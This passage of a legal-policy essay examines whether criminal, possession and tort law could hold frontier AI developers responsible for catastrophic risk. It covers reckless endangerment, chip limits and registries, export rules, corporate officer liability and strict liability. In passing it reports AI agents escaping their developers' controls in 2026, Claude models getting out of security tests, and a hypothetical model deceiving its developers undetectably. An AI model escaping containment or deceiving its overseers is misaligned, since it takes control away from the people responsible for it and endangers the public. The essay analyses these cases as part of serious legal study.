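A court that followed *Hall* might consider even a 1-in-2,000 risk substantial, because so many people could die. That reasoning needs a limit, because few jurors would imprison someone for a one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people, even though it amounts to eight expected deaths, 48 times as many as one trigger pull on a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded. The judges in *Hall* did not set a minimum probability, but the burden of proof may set one in practice, since the prosecution must prove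 beyond a reasonable doubt that the risk was substantial. A juror who saw a reasonable chance that Marcus and other critics are right to dismiss fears of extinction would have to acquit on a charge based on that risk.

Awareness of a risk is usually hard to prove, and courts infer it from a defendant's training and experience, as they could with a former ski racer. It is easier to prove for AI executives, who have discussed the danger in interviews and warned investors about it. However, someone can believe that AI might kill people without being aware that their own conduct makes this more likely. If Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe that their training runs reduce the danger, they may not be reckless, even if they are wrong. They could still be negligent, but negligence is not enough for reckless endangerment.

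This requirement also makes executives who speak openly about catastrophe easier to convict than those who avoid the subject, because prosecutors can use public statements as evidence. If prosecutors relied heavily on public warnings, companies would have a reason to stop giving them. Internal test results would be better evidence, because they concern a particular system and the people who decided to continue with it.

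Frontier AI is easier to justify than Malone's game with the revolver, which had no useful purpose, because AI may save lives. It is harder to justify than the surgeon's operation, because humanity is not certain to die without it and most of the people at risk have not agreed to it. Jurors would have to weigh the possible benefits of a whole technology against a danger that nobody can measure, a task better suited to a legislature. Their decision would be easier if the charge concerned a skipped safety test, because a developer that defended the training run by pointing to future medicines would also have to explain why it could not have pursued them with the test included. Buying compute is easier to justify than a training run, because the same chips also serve customers and support safety research.

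The last element is a gross departure from ordinary care. Paying for compute fails this element most clearly, because buying more chips than a competitor does not depart from any recognised standard. Training could meet it if a developer ignored obvious weaknesses in its containment, and release could meet it if the developer knew that the model's safeguards had failed. AI agents escaped their developers' controls in 2026, and *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (YAC News, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI missed warnings beforehand. If the warnings existed and the right people saw them, continuing without changes would be much harder to excuse than a first accident.

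### The drunk-driving argument against AI companies

In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences* (2026), the economist Dean Baker thinks criminal liability is the simplest way to make AI developers careful. He would welcome sensible regulation but does not trust the current federal government to provide it, so he looks to state prosecutors and civil suits. He thinks companies should be fully liable for the harm they cause, and their leaders should face prison as well as financial loss.

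Baker's argument has four steps:

1. Everyone knows that driving drunk greatly increases the chance of an accident, and for that reason the law allows prison for it.
2. The people who run AI companies know better than anyone that their products are potentially dangerous.
3. If they continue testing without appropriate safeguards, they endanger other people's lives and property for profit.
4. They should therefore face the same kind of punishment as drunk drivers.

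Baker concentrates on disasters smaller than extinction. An AI system might hack a city's traffic controls and cause crashes, falsify clinical trial data so that a dangerous drug wins approval, or destroy a bank's records. He considers each extremely unlikely, but millions or even billions of times more likely than extinction. He offers no calculation for this estimate, and many AI researchers would reject it. His case does not depend on it, because a prosecutor could prove that a hacked traffic system endangers drivers without persuading a jury that AI might kill everyone.

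His examples are mostly about punishment after a disaster, but the law against drunk driving applies before one. The analogy supports punishing unsafe testing even when nothing goes wrong, which is a stronger proposal than much of his article makes. He also calls the offence criminal negligence, but he accuses executives of knowing the danger and going ahead anyway, which is recklessness.

Baker objects to poor safeguards, not to the size of the companies' budgets. A developer could double its spending on compute and still satisfy him by testing its models safely, while he would compare a small developer with poor safeguards to a drunk driver. He does not define an appropriate safeguard. Drivers have a blood alcohol limit, but AI developers have no equivalent number, so a statute based on his analogy would have to specify the required tests and controls.

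Other people who want to use existing law compare AI development with a car chase or a badly built bridge. A fleeing driver who endangers an unwilling passenger can be prosecuted even if the car never crashes. A builder who uses weak materials endangers everyone who will cross the bridge, even though building bridges is useful work. Supporters of this approach also mention people who fire guns into the air and owners who fail to restrain dangerous animals.

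The bridge is the best of these comparisons because it separates a worthwhile project from careless work on it. Like a frontier model, a bridge has a legitimate purpose but endangers strangers if its builder cuts corners. It also weakens the claim about spending more than the other comparisons do, because no court would convict a builder for buying too much steel, and a more expensive bridge may be safer.

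Even supporters expect such a case to be unusual. They would probably begin with deaths that people already connect with chatbots, such as suicides, and argue that the companies knew their products could be dangerous. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI because a gunman allegedly used ChatGPT to help plan a university shooting that killed two people. A conviction would not establish that large training runs endanger the public, because harmful advice is a different danger from loss of control.

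### Objections to a prosecution

A developer's lawyers could object that AI has no settled standard of care. When a bridge fails, engineers can check its materials against a building code, and in the heater case the court could identify the wrong voltage and the missing part. Frontier developers still largely set their own safety rules, so a court would have no such code to consult.

This objection is strong, but it does not make a conviction impossible. The Model Penal Code's standard is the conduct of a law-abiding person, not of a typical AI company, so a whole industry could fall short of it. A company that broke its own safety rules would also find it hard to argue that it did not know what care required. The objection will weaken as laws and technical standards become more specific. For now, prosecution is most plausible where a developer skipped a precaution that almost everyone considers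 basic.

The defence could also point to choices that other people make later. A company that sells chips does not decide what its customer trains, and a developer does not choose how every user will behave. Under the Model Penal Code, a supplier becomes an accomplice only if its purpose is to promote or help a crime, so knowing that a customer takes risks is not enough. The Code also limits a developer's liability for what users do, because when a crime requires a harmful result, such as death, that result must not be too remote from the defendant's conduct or too accidental.

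A case Baker describes shows how responsibility can be shared between an AI developer and its users. A mistaken report from an AI system led the US Navy to believe that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for Iran's nuclear programme and to send helicopters to board it. Officers checked the information and recalled the helicopters before a confrontation. If shots had been fired, the developer could have argued that trained officers chose to rely on the report. A developer would find it much harder to blame an outsider if its own agent escaped during a test it had designed.

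Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants in civil cases from escaping liability by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A legal nonprofit relies on this law in its suit against OpenAI, which calls the suit "completely without merit". The law concerns harm to a plaintiff, so it does not settle whether a risk that harmed nobody is a crime. But its view of responsibility is sensible, because a company that builds an autonomous system knows that the system will make choices.

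Courts' reluctance to punish unprecedented risks is probably the biggest obstacle. Criminal law developed around familiar dangers such as guns, fires and speeding cars. A judge can recognise a new version of an old danger, such as someone fleeing in a van or a boat instead of a car, but human extinction caused by an AI system has no precedent. People also need fair warning of what the law forbids, and the *Griego* majority wanted a clear limit on how far prosecutors could stretch a general offence.

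Hall's case shows the limits of this reluctance. He was the first skier in the country convicted of killing someone in a collision on the slopes, and an investigator knew of only two other deadly collisions at Vail in eleven years. The Colorado judges still found that an ordinary law on recklessness could apply. But Cobb had died, and it was clear how a fast skier could kill a slow one. A prosecutor who charged a company with endangering humanity would have no death to point to and no agreed explanation of how one would happen. A charge based on a particular cyberattack would be easier to prove, but it would not cover most of the spending.

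### Why the comparison does not justify private force

The law would not support a bystander who used force to stop an AI developer, though comparing the developer to a man pointing a gun at a crowd might seem to justify it. David Krueger, an AI researcher and founder of the nonprofit Evitable, was urging people to take non-violent action when he used a similar image, saying that AI companies "have put a gun to all of our heads".

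Defence of others allows a person to use reasonable force against an unlawful attack that is happening or about to happen. Necessity is a broader defence for people who break a law to prevent a greater harm. The harm must be imminent, they must have no lawful way to prevent it, and their action must be reasonably likely to work. A bystander may be justified in taking the keys from a drunk person who is about to drive, but not in burning down the brewery that supplied the beer.

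Attacking an AI company does not meet these requirements. Even people who expect a catastrophe disagree about whether it is a few years or several decades away, so they cannot point to an attack that is about to begin. They can also vote, protest, sue, and lobby for new laws, and these lawful alternatives remain available even though they may be slow or unsuccessful.

In a much milder case of lawbreaking, members of the group Stop AI chained the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in February 2025 and sat in front of it. One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, planned to argue necessity at her trial, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Her lawyer subpoenaed Altman to testify, but a court cancelled the subpoena.

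The jury convicted her of trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. The SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business* (2026) notes that police had told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They therefore had a lawful alternative nearby, at least for the protest. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reports that the jurors were not persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law. She went to jail for 14 days, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). If fear of AI did not excuse a peaceful blockade, it would be even less likely to excuse violence.

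Yudkowsky (2026), who believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, makes one of the strongest arguments against private force. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argues that unlawful violence could not stop AI development, because if one researcher, executive or company disappeared, others would continue the work and competitors would buy the chips. On his view, closing 5% of the industry would only delay the disaster a little, not save 5% of humanity.

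Yudkowsky argues that a ban would have to apply everywhere, because a system built in another country could be just as deadly. He proposes a treaty that would gather the specialised chips in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He accepts that, if diplomacy failed, governments might have to use military force against a data centre that defied the ban.

Yudkowsky accepts that law depends on force, but he distinguishes lawful force from private attacks. People can learn the law's rules, predict what will happen if they break them, and avoid force by complying, whereas private attacks give them no such protection. Such attacks also frighten the public, whose support a treaty would need, and he cites evidence that non-violent movements succeed more often than violent ones.

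Readers can reject his forecast and still accept this argument, since people who consider the danger small have even less reason to excuse violence. His point about replacement also applies to criminal prosecution. Convicting one reckless executive would be lawful and might make other executives more careful, but it would not stop their companies.

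## Possession and preparation: punishing a person for holding dangerous means

Buying chips is more like buying explosives than driving drunk, because the buyer has not yet done anything dangerous with the purchase and may never do so. Criminal law still punishes some people at this stage through possession offences, which make it a crime to hold a dangerous thing without permission or a lawful purpose, even if the holder never uses it.

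### Why the law usually waits

Preparing for a crime is generally legal until it becomes an attempt. A would-be burglar can legally buy a ladder and a torch, partly because ordinary people buy them too. Another reason is that the burglar may still abandon the plan, and would have less reason to if buying the tools had already made him guilty.

Courts disagree about where an attempt begins. In *People v. Rizzo*, a New York case from 1927, four men, two of them with guns, drove around looking for a man they expected to be carrying a payroll. The police arrested them before they found him, and the state's highest court threw out Rizzo's conviction for attempted robbery because the men had never come dangerously near to committing one. The Model Penal Code requires only a "substantial step" that strongly confirms the person's criminal purpose, and it lists searching for the intended victim as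 an example.

Neither test would catch an AI developer that hopes to avoid a disaster, because an attempt generally requires a purpose to commit the crime.

Possession offences do not require such a purpose. In 1927 it was already a crime in New York to have an unlicensed pistol, wherever its owner was taking it. Prosecutors do not have to prove a plan, or even that the defendant put anyone at substantial risk, because the legislature has already decided that the thing is too dangerous to hold without permission. Like drunk-driving laws, possession laws convict some people who would never have hurt anyone. Legislators are most willing to accept this when waiting for an attempt would leave the police too little time to prevent a disaster.

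### Germs, explosives and plutonium

U.S. federal law (18 U.S.C. § 175) contains two main offences concerning biological agents. The first is knowingly developing or possessing an agent for use as a weapon, which carries up to life in prison. The second, which Congress added in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, carries up to ten years and does not require any plan to use a weapon. It covers knowingly possessing an agent "of a type or in a quantity" that a peaceful purpose, such as genuine research, does not reasonably justify in the circumstances. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2004) describes the second offence as broader than the first.

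The statute does not set a limit in grams. A vaccine laboratory could probably justify a few vials of plague bacteria, but a person who kept the same vials in a kitchen freezer could not. The laboratory might also be unable to justify holding a hundred times more than its experiments needed. The possession offence excludes agents in their natural environment, so a farmer does not commit it by having anthrax spores in the soil.

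Explosives law relies more on permits. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, an ordinary person may not knowingly receive explosives without a licence or permit, and people convicted of serious crimes may not possess them. Licensed dealers must record each buyer's identity and intended use, and report a theft within 24 hours of discovering it. TRAC, a research project that tracks federal prosecutions, lists penalties of up to ten years in prison for breaking the main rules. ATF, the federal agency that regulates explosives, offers occasional users a limited permit that lasts a year and allows up to six deliveries.

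Some exemptions depend on intended use, sometimes with a limit on quantity. ATF's *Is black powder subject to regulation under federal explosives laws?* explains that people may have up to 50 pounds of commercially made black powder without a permit if they intend to use it only for sport, recreation or cultural events in antique firearms and similar devices. Federal regulations (*27 C.F.R. Subpart H*) also exempt gasoline and fertilizers when companies make or sell them for their intended purposes.

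The rules for nuclear material are the strictest. NRC's *Domestic Licensing of Special Nuclear Material*, issued by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, forbids people to own or possess plutonium, uranium-233 or enriched uranium without a licence, apart from a few exemptions. Licence holders have to keep records and file reports from one gram upwards, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Their security duties increase with the amount. The highest category begins at 5,000 grams on this formula:

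grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

Uranium-235 counts toward the score only if the uranium is enriched to at least 20%. A site with 3,000 grams of it and 1,000 grams of plutonium scores 5,500, which puts the site in the highest category, though neither amount alone would. Plutonium has a higher weight because a bomb needs less of it. NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM* says the categories reflect the risk of someone using the material in a nuclear explosive.

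### How AI chips compare

These laws all concern things whose main danger is well understood. They treat larger or purer quantities as more worrying, and they rest on the assumption that few people outside certain kinds of work have an innocent reason to hold such quantities. People who have a reason can get permission. AI chips fit some parts of this pattern better than others.

| | Biological agents, explosives and nuclear material | AI chips |
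|---|---|---|
| Is the main danger known? | Yes: disease, blast or a nuclear bomb | Only partly, because it depends on what the chips run |
| Does quantity indicate danger? | Usually, together with type | Roughly, but time can replace quantity |
| Are innocent uses rare at that quantity? | Yes, outside fields such as mining and medical research | No, because large clusters serve many ordinary customers |
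| Can the state license legitimate holders? | Yes | Yes, because large clusters are few and easy to find |

A chip, unlike plutonium, is dangerous only if someone runs dangerous software on it. The same cluster can forecast the weather, search for new drugs or train a model that is good at hacking. Chips are therefore more like fertilizer than dynamite. Terrorists used fertilizer in the bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995, yet federal explosives rules still exempt fertilizer sold to farmers. A possession offence would suit a trained model better than chips, because testers can at least check whether the model helps people make weapons or break into computers.

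Quantity is also a less exact guide for chips than for plutonium. The NRC's rules treat more than 450 grams of plutonium as a critical mass, meaning enough for a chain reaction under some conditions. Chips have no equivalent threshold, and a cluster of 10,001 can do little that a cluster of 10,000 cannot. Half as many chips can often do the same computation in twice the time, but someone with half the plutonium needed for a bomb cannot make up the shortfall by waiting. Still, quantity can clearly separate a large developer from a hobbyist. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI will soon have about 1.44 million AI chips in operation.

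The biggest problem with copying the law on biological agents is that chips have innocent uses. If it were a crime to hold more chips than a peaceful purpose reasonably justified, OpenAI could point to the people who use ChatGPT. It could also cite research, which the biological statute treats as a peaceful purpose. The largest buyers would therefore have some of the best defences, and prosecutors would be more likely to succeed against a small, secretive group that could not explain its purchases.

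Licensing suits chips best, because big data centres are hard to hide. But licensing would not make heavy spending a crime. A licensed mining company can buy explosives by the truckload, while someone who buys one stick of dynamite without a permit breaks the law. If governments licensed chips in the same way, a company could spend as much as it liked if it met the conditions. To outlaw the spending itself, governments would have to refuse a licence to everyone above a certain size, which would amount to a cap on compute.

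### The comparison with uranium

Supporters of chip controls often compare chips with enriched uranium. The physics of a simple atomic bomb has been public for decades, and research took up less than a tenth of the Manhattan Project's budget. Making the uranium and plutonium was much harder, so governments that want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons concentrate on the material. Supporters see AI as similar because the basic design of a language model is public, but advanced chips require rare machines and suppliers in several countries. They argue that a government that controlled the chips would not need to watch every programmer.

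This is a good argument for controlling chips instead of ideas, if governments want to control AI at all, but it does not show that chips are as dangerous as uranium. The comparison also fails once a model is trained. A country with one nuclear bomb needs more material to build a second, but anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it at almost no cost and run it on far fewer chips than training it required. Controls on chips can therefore delay the first dangerous model but are much less useful once copies have spread.

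### The eight-chip limit

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the research nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, have proposed something close to a possession offence for chips. They would make it illegal for an individual to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, an Nvidia chip that was standard for AI work in 2024. A typical server holds eight of these chips, which cost at least $30,000 each, or at least $240,000 in total.

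Their argument is about which mistake is worse:

1. Nobody knows how large a cluster has to be before it becomes dangerous.
2. If the limit is too low, some people will have trouble with interesting projects.
3. If the limit is too high, everyone may die.
4. The second mistake is so much worse that governments should choose a limit that is probably too low, without trying to find the exact point at which danger begins.

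The limit of eight H100s is very low by present standards. Eight H100s perform about 10²³ FLOP in a year, assuming 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each. They would need about three years to match the compute used for OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, and about 200 years to match the outside estimate for GPT-4, even if those models fitted in their memory. SpaceXAI has 1.44 million chips, which is 180,000 times the limit, and many of them are faster than an H100.

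The argument is reasonable if a small cluster has a realistic chance of causing extinction, but without some evidence of that, it can justify almost any restriction. Suppose a limit did as much harm each year as a thousand deaths. On a simple count of expected deaths, it would be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly probability of extinction by more than one in eight million:

1,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.000000125

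Nobody can rule out such a small effect with a limit of eight chips, or with a limit of one. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a reason to stop at eight, and their reason is that this limit still imposes little burden. Someone who thinks the burden is greater, or the danger more remote, can accept their reasoning and choose a much higher limit.

The burden would depend mostly on how the law defined "unmonitored". Universities and hospitals could keep larger clusters if inspectors were able to check them cheaply. US law already takes a similar approach to plastic explosives, generally making it illegal to possess one without a detection agent, a chemical that helps security staff find it. A U.S. Code provision allows a defence for small amounts used only in lawful research, training or forensic work, but the defendant has to prove it. A chip law could exempt small research clusters on the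 same terms. Chips are harder to monitor without intruding on their owners, though, because a record of what a chip has computed might expose patients' files or unpublished research, whereas a detection agent reveals only that an explosive is present.

Critics can also object on grounds of liberty. When Congress passed the main explosives law in 1970, it said it did not want to place "undue or unnecessary" burdens on people who used explosives lawfully. Defenders of the eight-chip limit have to explain why computers, which have far more lawful uses, should be treated more strictly. They can reply that AI may threaten everyone rather than a single building. The strength of that reply depends on how likely the threat is.

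Yudkowsky and Soares raise the most serious practical problem themselves. They expect the amount of compute needed to build a powerful AI to fall, because researchers can study existing models and find more efficient methods. Patel and Han's small-scale experiments suggest that better data and designs make compute almost twice as productive every year. If that continued and applied to large models, a year-long training run on eight H100s could match GPT-4 by about 2031. GPT-4 did not cause a catastrophe, but the same trend would eventually bring more dangerous models within the limit. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered ordinary home computers.

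For this reason Yudkowsky and Soares also want to ban the research. A ban would restrict freedom much more than the limit on chips would. It would also go further than explosives law, which punishes teaching someone to make a bomb only if the teacher intends or knows that someone will use the lesson for a violent federal crime. A researcher who published a more efficient training method would usually have no such intention or knowledge.

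### Keeping a register of chips

Any limit on possession requires officials to know who has the chips. A 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, described how a chip registry could work. Fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced AI chips, and the makers already marked each chip with a unique number that was hard to remove. A registry would record each chip's number and owner, and would be updated whenever the chip changed owners, broke or went out of use. Governments already keep similar records of cars and nuclear material.

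Regulators cannot tell from a list of owners how the chips are being used. The article therefore proposed that anyone with a large number of chips should register each big training run in advance, stating what model they planned to train, how the previous one had performed in tests and what safety measures they would use. The data centre could file its own report as a check. To verify the developer's account, regulators could use a method suggested by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, in which chips occasionally save a snapshot of their work. Inspectors would compare the snapshots with the registered plan without seeing the model's most sensitive details. According to the article, parts of this method were still unsolved research problems, and it might leak trade secrets.

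It also considered whether developers could avoid the registry by spreading the work over ordinary computers. Training GPT-3 would have taken about 10,000 laptops running for a month. The laptops would have cost $24 million, compared with less than $1 million for the same job on AI chips. Slow connections between laptops would have made this approach impractical even at that price. Evasion through rented chips is a more immediate concern. A registry of owners would include SpaceX, for example, but omit Anthropic, which rents from it, so a useful registry would also have to record large customers.

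A registry is the least restrictive of these ideas because it does not prohibit any purchases. It would also provide a count of the chips and some information about their use, which a spending figure does not. Criminal penalties could then apply to people who hid a cluster or lied about a training run, offences that are easier to define and prove than endangering humanity.

### A licence for remote access

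The United States already requires a licence for some access to compute, depending on who will use it. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to subsidiaries of Chinese companies, even those outside China. But Chinese companies could still rent time on chips that others owned.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if the owner of a data centre starts serving such customers later. Data centres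 that were already serving them have ninety days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's rated speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is 95 times the limit Yudkowsky and Soares propose, but still small for a frontier developer. At the rate used above, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, to stop companies from dividing a large cluster into small ones. Nuclear regulators do something similar when a licence holder keeps material at neighbouring sites.

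Officials have also begun to ask for the kind of information a registry would collect. For certain chip exports to China, the Federal Register (2026) requires the buyer to screen its remote customers, the exporter to list remote users in China and several other countries, and an independent laboratory to test every shipment. A government can therefore count chips, set a threshold and demand to know who is using them, though it is too early to tell how well the November rule works.

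The rule is meant to protect national security. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, says it wants to stop foreign companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions on American technology. The rule resembles the ban on convicted criminals possessing explosives, since it singles out users whom the government distrusts. A Chinese company may need a licence to rent 800 chips even if its safeguards are excellent, while an American company with poor safeguards can rent a million. While tightening controls on chips, the rule also removed the export classification that specifically controlled the weights of AI models, the numbers that make up a trained model. The government had announced in 2025 that it would not enforce the policy that created this classification.

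## How the law treats dangerous enterprises

Railways, food companies and chemical plants endangered strangers long before AI companies did, and courts and legislatures developed different rules for them than for drunk drivers and people who hoard explosives. The rules for these enterprises punish more lightly, but they often require a prosecutor or victim to prove less. If they were more lenient throughout, critics would be right to complain that an AI company gets away with what an individual could not.

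### Crimes committed by companies

A company has no mind, so a court needs a rule for deciding what it knew or intended. In US federal law, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court accepted this rule in 1909, in a case about a railway that paid illegal rebates on sugar shipments. The Model Penal Code is narrower. For most serious crimes, it requires that the board or a senior manager authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated the offence.

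Prosecutors can charge a company with a crime of recklessness. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a van hit a Ford Pinto from behind in 1978 and the car caught fire, killing three teenagers. They argued that Ford knew the fuel tank was dangerous and failed to deal with it. The judge let the case go to trial, but the jury acquitted the company in 1980. The charge concerned one defect in one model, not the size of Ford's investment in factories.

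In 2018, a worn-out power line owned by the Californian utility PG&E started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. It was already on probation for breaking pipeline safety rules before a gas explosion that killed eight people. The judge said a human defendant could have faced 90 years in prison. PG&E received the maximum fine of about $3.5 million, or roughly $41,000 per death.

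Anthropic's commitments for the coming year average $5.9 billion a month, so a $3.5 million fine would equal less than half an hour's worth of those commitments. The critics have a strong case here, because a penalty that small cannot influence a company of that size. Courts have other powers, such as appointing a monitor to supervise a convicted company, but PG&E was already under supervision when the Camp Fire began.

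### Officers with the power to prevent a crime

Legislators can also hold the people in charge responsible. In the early 1970s John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 874 shops and about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse and later in its Baltimore warehouse, and wrote to Park about both. When they returned to Baltimore, conditions had improved, but there were still rodents near the food.

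Acme pleaded guilty to violating the federal food and drug law. Park fought the charges, saying that he had assigned employees he trusted to keep the warehouses clean. The jury convicted him, and the court fined him $250. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction six to three. Under what lawyers now call the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an officer is guilty if he had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and failed to do so. The prosecution does not have to prove that he intended the violation or even knew about it, but he can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

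This standard is stricter than reckless endangerment, which requires awareness of the risk. No one has to fall ill either, because the statute makes it an offence to store food in conditions where it may become contaminated. Penalties are usually modest, but in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for a father and son who ran an egg company whose products had caused a large salmonella outbreak. One of the three judges dissented, objecting to prison for people who had not been shown to know about the contamination.

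The responsible corporate officer doctrine can make AI executives guilty only if a statute defines the violation, as federal food and drug law does. Congress has passed no comparable statute for frontier AI. If it made it an offence to train a highly capable model without specified containment, prosecutors could charge the executive who had the power to stop the training run. They would not have to prove what that executive believed about the risk of human extinction, so an executive whose company had warned the public would be no easier to convict than one whose company had kept quiet.

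Officers can also go to prison for deliberately breaking safety rules. Don Blankenship, the chief executive of the coal company Massey Energy, served a year for conspiring to violate federal mine safety standards. An explosion at one of the company's mines had killed 29 men in 2010, but the prosecution did not have to prove that Blankenship caused it. A law that gave AI developers specific duties would likewise make it easier to bring a case against one without having to show how a catastrophe would happen.

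### Britain's offence of exposing the public to risk

In Britain, section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to run their businesses so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, they do not put the public's health or safety at risk. Breaking this duty is a crime even if nobody gets hurt, as drunk driving is.

The Court of Appeal considered the limits of the offence in *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993). Inspectors had found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease, a serious form of pneumonia, in the water of the air-conditioning system at the Science Museum in London. The museum's lawyers argued that the prosecution had to show that the bacteria had escaped into air that people might breathe. The court rejected this and upheld the conviction. It interpreted "risk" as the possibility of danger, so the prosecution had to prove only that the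 bacteria might have escaped and reached the public.

The risk must still be real, as opposed to fanciful or hypothetical. The same court held this in 2008, when it overturned the conviction of a headmaster after a three-year-old pupil jumped from some steps at his school and hit his head, the kind of accident that happens to children everywhere. Anyone who used Section 3 against an AI developer over extinction would first have to show that extinction is a real risk. A prosecution over agents that might break into a hospital's computers would have a much better chance, because agents have already broken into other organisations' systems.

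Once the prosecution proves a real risk, the company must show that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. A 1949 judgment about a coal mine requires a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. If a disaster would kill a million people, a test that lowered its chance by one in 100,000 would save ten lives on average, worth $100 million at the US value of $10 million each. A developer could hardly refuse to spend $50 million on that test, and even $150 million might not be grossly disproportionate.

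English judges set a company's fine according to its turnover, its culpability and the seriousness of the harm it risked, so a large company pays more than a small one for the same failure. Directors can also face up to two years in prison if the company broke the law with their consent or through their neglect.

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 covers work in Great Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. Parliament wrote the Act with factories and building sites in mind, so a court would have to decide whether it applies to training an AI model, though the wording is broad enough to allow it. But a company that buys chips and never uses them exposes nobody to risk, and a company that runs them safely has a defence. Section 3 therefore supports comparing a careless developer to a dangerous individual, but it doesn't support the claim that a large budget is an offence.

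### Paying for harm: negligence

Most legal claims against dangerous businesses are civil, which means victims sue for compensation. In a negligence case, they must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury.

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is required when:

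cost of the precaution < probability of the accident × size of the loss

Suppose a $50 million security test would remove a 1% chance that an AI agent causes $10 billion of damage. The expected saving is $100 million, so a developer that skipped the test would be negligent. If the chance were 0.1%, the saving would be only $10 million and the developer could reasonably skip it.

Victims can also cite what AI companies have promised to do. OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that asks developers to commission outside safety checks and track risks during training. The accord sets no mandatory timeline and no penalty, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Even so, a developer that signed it and then skipped the checks would struggle to convince a jury that those checks were unreasonable.

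Negligence law has two weaknesses as protection against a catastrophe. First, a victim has to identify a precaution that the company should have taken, and for some dangers there may not be one yet. Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher, says Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, so a developer might take every precaution a reasonable expert could suggest and still lose control. Second, courts rarely consider whether a company should have carried on the activity at all. After a car accident, for example, a judge may consider whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth making. How much a developer spends on compute is a question about the activity itself, so negligence law mostly doesn't cover it.

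### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Some activities are so dangerous that whoever engages in them must pay for any harm they cause, even after taking every reasonable precaution, a rule called strict liability. Blasting with dynamite is the standard American example. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs, lists six factors that courts weigh when deciding whether an activity qualifies.

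| Factor | Training frontier AI |
|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Clear for cyberattacks, disputed for extinction |
| Harm likely to be great | Yes, by the developers' own account |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Disputed, because some accidents came from avoidable mistakes |
| Not in common usage | Many people use AI, but only a handful of companies train frontier models |
| Unsuitable location | Hardly relevant, since software can do harm far from the data centre |
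| Danger outweighs value to the community | Depends on estimates that differ enormously |

A later edition reduces these to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

Whether reasonable care could prevent the harm is likely to be the hardest point. In 1979 a railway car leaked acrylonitrile, a poisonous and flammable chemical, in a yard near Chicago, and the authorities made the railway company that ran the yard pay nearly $1 million for the clean-up. The company sued the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability because careful maintenance could have prevented the leak. Judge Posner thought negligence law was adequate for accidents of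 that kind.

AI developers could make the same argument about several of the escapes in 2026. Claude models got out of security tests because somebody had misconfigured the networks, a mistake that a competent engineer could have avoided. The argument would fail for a model that deceived its developers in a way no known test could detect. Courts might therefore treat one AI accident as ordinary carelessness and another as the result of an abnormally dangerous activity.

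Strict liability would also change how much of an activity companies carry on. A developer that has to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to train fewer dangerous models, as well as to train them more carefully. No other rule that courts already apply comes as close to treating spending on compute as a safety concern. But liability still depends on harm, so a developer that doubled its compute without causing more harm would owe nothing extra.

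### Making developers pay for near misses

In a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argued that ordinary compensation would leave developers too willing to take extreme risks. His argument runs as follows:

1. A developer will take enough care only if it expects to pay for all the harm it risks causing.
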